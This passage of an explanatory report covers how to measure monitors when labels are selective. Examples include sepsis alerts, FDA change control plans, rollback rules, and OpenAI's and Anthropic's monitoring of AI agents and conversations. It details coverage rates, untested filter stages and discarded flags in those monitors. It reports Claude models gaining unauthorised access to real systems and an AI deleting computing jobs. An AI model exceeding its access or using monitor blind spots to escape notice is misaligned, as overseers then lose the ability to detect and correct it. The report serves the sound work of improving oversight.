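Every patient here has a recorded outcome, unlike in bail and blocked payments, where some outcomes are missing. But the monitor has already influenced the patients these labels describe, so waiting longer doesn't help, and neither does weighting each label by its chance of being recorded.

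This can badly distort the comparison between an old version and an update. Suppose the hospital runs a new version silently alongside the live one. The new version would also catch 80 of the 100 patients, but it misses a different 20. Doctors never see its alerts, so all 20 patients whom only the new version flags develop sepsis and count in its favour. Of the 20 whom only the live version flags, treatment prevents sepsis in ten, so only the other ten are recorded as misses for the new version. Its recorded miss rate is 10 / 60 = 17%, half that of the live version. If the hospital switched versions and repeated the test, the old version would have half the recorded miss rate of the new one.

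The hospital could withhold some alerts at random, much as Stripe lets through some payments that its model would block, but few doctors would accept this for a condition that can kill within days. A fairer test assigns patients or wards at random to one version or the other and counts all cases of sepsis in each group. In the example, both versions lead to 60 cases per 1,000 patients, so the test correctly shows no difference. However, the hospital would need about 8,000 patients per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 60 cases per 1,000 to 50. Experts could also judge each case from the information available before the alert, which avoids the effect of treatment but depends on their opinion.

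### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned updates without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance is mostly not binding, and the FDA stresses in slides about it that the plans are optional.

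Several of its recommendations address the problems above:

- The manufacturer should compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version. This catches some bio-creep, though Feng and colleagues' policy also compares the update with every version in between.
- The manufacturer should fix the acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it should record the failure and not release the update.
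- Developers should have no access to the test data. If they use the same test set repeatedly, they should explain how they will avoid learning too much about it from the results.
- The manufacturer should explain how it will keep its data relevant as patients and medical practice change.
- The manufacturer should consider whether the labels contain errors, and whether the device tends to make the same ones.

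The guidance sets no minimum number of labels. In an appendix, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will determine the sample size but leaves the answer to them. That is sensible because the number depends heavily on the margin and on how common the disease is. But the guidance sets no general limit on bad approvals over a series of updates, so a manufacturer could test each update at a 5% error rate and let the errors accumulate, unless the FDA objected when it reviewed the plan.

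The policy has changed little since then. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found the December 2024 text close to the 2023 draft, except that it covers all AI, not only machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) still recommends the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the 2025 version also explains when a change requires a new application.

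### When to roll back

A rollback rule, which sets out when the operator returns to an earlier version, has to specify what happens when the labels are inconclusive, as they often will be soon after an update. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 15%, and reviewers find 20 errors in 200 random cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% lower bound is about 1% and the upper bound about 19%. An alarm like Podkopaev and Ramdas's would let the new version continue because it requires proof of harm, while a gate like Drift2Act's would stop it because it requires proof of safety.

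If the old version is still available and has a good record, requiring proof that an update is safe makes more sense than requiring proof that it is harmful, which would let a bad update run until enough people had been hurt to show it. The operator can release the update to a small share of cases first and roll it back if the upper bound is not below the limit after a fixed number of labels.

Rolling back is less useful when the traffic has changed and the model hasn't, because the earlier version was not trained on the new cases either. In Lamaakal and colleagues' simulations, rollback reduced the error rate by 4 points under input drift and 6 under concept drift, while retraining reduced it by 8.5 and 10.5. An operator who has kept the old version can compare both versions on the same recent labelled cases before deciding. If the monitor's alerts affect the outcomes, as with sepsis, the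 comparison will be biased towards whichever version was not live.

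## How OpenAI and Anthropic check their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their customers' conversations and their own AI agents, which write code and run experiments inside the companies. People could read only a tiny fraction of this activity, so both companies use AI models as reviewers. The reviewers produce many proxy labels quickly, but the companies need ground-truth labels to find out how often the reviewers are wrong.

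### A random sample of what the probes clear

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal agents for unauthorised behaviour. Activation probes come first, then a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and finally people. According to a press summary, the probes pass on any activity they flag as suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest.

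The random 5% makes it possible to estimate what the probes miss, much as Pinterest's random audits do for its monitor. Each reviewed case from the 5% counts 20 times in the estimate. Unlike in Pinterest's audits, AI models give the first verdicts.

At OpenAI, people see the cases that the AI reviewers escalate. An incident that a reviewer clears gets no human label, even if it was in the random 5%. The probes are therefore randomly audited but the reviewers are not, and the human labels are still selective. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which would fill the gap if people read a random selection of the cases that the reviewers cleared.

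### Why 600 misses can look like 1,460

Suppose the operator of the chatbot in the earlier example copied this design. After the new attack, the monitor clears 98,610 conversations, of which 600 are harmful. The AI reviewer checks a random 5% of the cleared conversations. It catches 80% of the harmful ones it checks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
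|---|---|---|
| Cleared conversations | 98,110 | 98,610 |
| Harmful ones among them | 100 | 600 |
| Conversations in the 5% sample | 4,906 | 4,931 |
| Harmful ones in the sample | 5 | 30 |
| Correct flags by the reviewer | 4 | 24 |
| Wrong flags by the reviewer | 49 | 49 |
| All flags, multiplied by 20 | 1,060 | 1,460 |

The operator would estimate 1,460 missed conversations when there are 600. Since the monitor caught 900 harmful conversations, the estimated miss rate would be 62%, while the true rate is 40%. In the quiet week, the estimated rate would be 54% and the true rate 10%. Misses have risen sixfold from the quiet week, but the estimated number of misses has risen by only 38%, because most of it consists of false alarms that were already present then.

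### Correcting for the reviewer's errors

Let s be the share of harmful cases the reviewer catches and f the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Then

**reported share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)**

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true share = (reported share − f) ÷ (s − f)**

In the example, the reviewer flags 1.48% of the sample, so the true share is (1.48% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.61%, or 600 conversations.

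The operator has to know s and f, and only people can measure them. When harm is rare, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the operator believes f is 1%, the corrected estimate is about 350 misses when f is really 0.8% and about 850 when it is really 1.2%. To measure f to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,500 harmless conversations. If they instead labelled 9,500 random cleared conversations and counted the misses, their estimate would usually be within about 155 of the true number, which is more accurate than the corrected estimate. The correction saves labelling only if the operator can use the same f for many weeks, and f will change if the harmless traffic does. Prediction-powered estimates avoid measuring s and f separately, but they also need a random sample of human labels.

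Dealing with the false alarms takes much less work if people read only the 73 conversations that the reviewer flagged and confirm the 24 that are harmful. Multiplying 24 by 20 gives 480, and dividing by s gives an estimate of 600 without using f. A single week's estimate would usually fall between about 370 and 830. In the quiet week, people would read 53 conversations and confirm about four. A jump from four confirmed misses to 24 is very unlikely to be chance, so this design could reveal the attack within a week. The planned test, which used human labels alone, needed 1,275 of them.

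This works if the reviewer detects the new attack. If the reviewer catches 80% of the old misses but only 10% of the new ones, people will confirm six or seven misses, and the operator will estimate about 160 misses when there are 600. To find the others, people have to read conversations the reviewer did not flag. A random 200 of these from the sample would have a 62% chance of including at least one miss.

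In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI compares AI reviewers with human experts. The reviewers looked for misbehaviour by ChatGPT and rated its severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings matched the experts' best, followed by those of the older models o3 and then o1. The models' F1 scores followed the same order.

F1 isn't enough for the correction, though, because it depends on how common harm is. The reviewer in the example would have an F1 of 0.88 on a half-harmful test set and 0.47 on the conversations the monitor cleared. Sheahan's test set, by design, contained more bad behaviour than live traffic does. An operator could still use such a set to measure s and f if its harmful and harmless cases each resembled the live ones.

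The reviewers also searched selectively, looking at conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. They are a good place to look for new problems, but if they made up a tenth of all conversations, they would contain only about 18% of the violations.

### Testing on incidents that someone noticed

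OpenAI also runs its monitor on recorded incidents. According to the press summary, the monitor escalated 79.6% of them as urgent and marked 91.4% for misalignment review, so about one in 12 was not marked for that review. The summary also reports that results differed widely between reviewing models, which means an operator who replaces the reviewing model has to measure s and f again.

These rates are probably better than the rates for all incidents would be, because an incident is recorded only if someone or something notices it. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 obvious incidents and 100 subtle ones, and staff notice 90 of the obvious incidents and ten of the subtle ones. If the monitor catches 95% of obvious incidents and 40% of subtle ones, it will catch about 90% of the recorded incidents but only 68% of all 200. Weighting can't correct this bias, because nobody knows what chance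 each incident had of being noticed. The bias is even larger if the monitor itself raised the first alarm for some of the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic did not notice these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. A test set of incidents recorded before that review would have contained none of the three.

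OpenAI adds simulated attacks to its tests. These attacks don't depend on anyone having noticed a real incident, but they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own agents

Anthropic gives more detail about its internal monitoring in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6, read the agents' activity after the fact. The first reads what an agent writes, including its reasoning. It covers all output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output involving tools. The second also reads the prompts. It covers 25% of agents' actions through the most common software, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the first monitor flags.

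The second monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it checks, and filters discard 95% of those flags. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying cases from both monitors, and researchers read about 50 a week. Researchers can therefore miss an incident because it was not sampled, the monitor did not flag it, or the filters or summarising tool left it out.

Anthropic tested the last stage by hiding five transcripts of misbehaviour in a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28% to 99%. Anthropic says it did not run a similar test on the filters for the first monitor, and that it regularly changes them without evaluating how many real problems still reach the researchers.

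This means the filters are updated without a safety check, though a basic one would take little work. After each change, staff could plant 20 transcripts containing misbehaviour and count how many reach the researchers. If all 20 did, staff could say with 95% confidence that the filters keep at least 86% of such transcripts. The result would apply only to misbehaviour like that in the planted transcripts, but it would reveal whether a filter had accidentally started discarding obvious cases.

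In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither flag reached the researchers, probably because the monitor's last stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Someone must have learned of the deletions another way, and a less noticeable mistake might have left no trace except the discarded flags.

Some human review at Anthropic doesn't depend on the monitors' scores. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, and chose a substantial minority of them without model scores, such as at random or by text search. They did not find many important misses. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were chosen at random. If there were 300 and none contained a miss, the 95% upper bound on the share of transcripts with misses would be about 1%. That would be reassuring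 about common failures, but a sample of that size would reveal little about rare ones.

Anthropic argues that it can rely on the monitoring because a misaligned model would probably misbehave more than once. If the system catches one incident in five, and each detection is independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten incidents is 89%. If the monitor can't distinguish the ten incidents, it may catch all of them or none, and the chance stays near 20%.

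Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers newer models and again has separate sections on evaluating offline monitoring and on its limitations. The argument about repeated misbehaviour matters there too. According to thezvi's summary, one of the report's main claims is that a model would have to think about causing serious harm so much that it would be caught at least once. thezvi is sceptical, partly because of the test incidents that went unnoticed.

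Those incidents also show why coverage matters. At the time of the Mythos Preview report, offline monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, although Anthropic kept logs of all the training runs and most of the evaluations. Anthropic can search these logs later, but the unmonitored cases cannot be labeled until someone does. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most of its other internal use of agents.

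### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has a cheaper proxy label for customers' conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the company, describes how Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds. A short added instruction asks whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The user doesn't see the instruction or Claude's answers. The model still has the results of processing the conversation in memory, so the assessment adds less than 2% to the computing cost, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report.

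At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is itself a language model prompted to look for harm, so these figures measure agreement between two models, not the share of harmful conversations that either one catches. With this much agreement, Claude Fable 5's cheaper assessment can replace much of the expensive classifier's work.

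Suppose the stronger classifier catches all 1,000 familiar harmful conversations in the chatbot example but none of the 500 that use the new attack. The table compares two versions of self-assessment, one that misses the new attack and one that finds 300 of the 500. Each version also wrongly flags 995 harmless conversations.

| | Misses the new attack | Finds 300 of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations flagged | 780 | 780 |
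| Agreement with the stronger classifier's flags | 78% | 78% |
| True share of harmful conversations caught | 52% | 72% |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The second version is much better, but it looks slightly worse when judged by the stronger classifier's labels, because its 300 new finds count as false alarms. An operator who insisted on an apparent false-alarm rate of 1% would have to raise the threshold and could lose some of those finds. A person has to read the disputed conversations to tell which model is right.

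Shared mistakes are likely here because Claude learned self-assessment from a stronger model. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos Preview applied Anthropic's full rules to example conversations, and Claude was trained to reproduce its assessments. Further training rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priorities close to Mythos Preview's. If Mythos Preview misses a type of harm, Claude probably will too, and their assessments will agree.

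One experiment suggests that Claude learned more than a list of examples. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as much of the removed type of harm. This is encouraging for new kinds of misuse, but Claude was already familiar with cyberattacks and fraud from its general training, so the experiment doesn't test a kind of harm that none of the models would recognise.

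The strongest evidence for self-assessment comes from cases that Anthropic's other methods missed. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse of this kind since June 2026. 凤凰网 reports that, in one case, self-assessment found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led the company to a group that was using Claude to automate romance scams. These finds show that the older classifiers had gaps, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate because nobody knows how many cases every method missed.

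Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has also helped to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Confirmed finds are especially useful for this because they are harmful cases that another classifier cleared, so they would never appear among its alerts. Developers can add such cases to that classifier's training data, but they should hold some back to test whether the retrained version catches similar ones. They should also mix the training cases with ordinary traffic, because 100,000 conversations from one customer would be an even narrower sample than the known errors that spoiled Pinterest's retraining.

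### An image classifier's precision in live use

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, for use by vetted organisations. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how the classifier was built and how well it works, covers offline tests and online evaluation separately and has a section on how to understand precision online. The distinction matters because offline tests use images with known labels, while in live use the labels usually come from reviewing what the classifier flags.

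Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the other two figures. For example, if the old tool flags 1,000 images and 200 are abusive, its precision is 20%. If the new one flags 520 and also finds 200 abusive images, its precision is 200 / 520 = 38%.

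This helps reviewers, because the work is distressing and they have half as many images to look at. But, like the chatbot's alert queue, the comparison can't reveal abusive images that both tools miss.

Results from early users are hard to compare. One company's reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At another company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure is precision at a strict threshold, while the second also depends on the company's rules for banning people. Abusive images may also be more common at one company than at the other, which would affect precision.

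*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the offline tests, the classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Reviewers who saw only flagged images could miss this gap, because precision could be the same for every group.

Retraining on confirmed flags could also preserve the gap between groups. If each group had 1,000 abusive images, the new training set would include 613 from the group the classifier handles worst and at least 845 from each of the others. To correct the gap, developers need labelled images chosen independently of the classifier's flags. OpenAI had some because the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave it controlled access to data from past cases. Those cases are also a selected sample, because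 someone had to discover and report them. Rodriguez and colleagues accordingly say that a realistic test set will lead to unequal protection.

### Published label rates, delays and update rules

The published sampling rates mostly describe how much activity the AI reviewers see. For OpenAI's internal monitor, the known rate is 5% of cleared activity. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives several such rates, along with the number of cases researchers read, which is about 50 a week. Outsiders can't convert that number into a label rate without the total number of cases. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure for human review.

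Less information is available on delays. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. Those accounts should reach a person within about a day, but the time until a confirmed verdict isn't public. Neither company appears to have published a typical delay for its internal monitors.

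The largest gap is in the rules for updating monitors. OpenAI's model card describes how the company selected the image classifier it launched. But neither company seems to have published general criteria for replacing a monitor, such as the largest acceptable rise in the miss rate or a requirement to compare each version with earlier ones. The FDA recommends that makers of medical AI set their acceptance criteria in advance.

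One of Anthropic's own updates shows why such criteria would help. It replaced the second of its internal monitors with a version that reasons before giving a verdict. These are some of the results for the two versions:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour, flagged | 92% | 100% |
| Real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour, flagged | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
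| Internal traffic, flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The new version did better on the artificial transcripts but caught one fewer of the real ones, though a difference of one in seven could easily be chance. It also flagged about three times as much traffic, so some of its gain may come from a lower effective threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones. To check, Anthropic could set both versions to flag 1% of the same stored traffic and compare how many harmful transcripts each catches.
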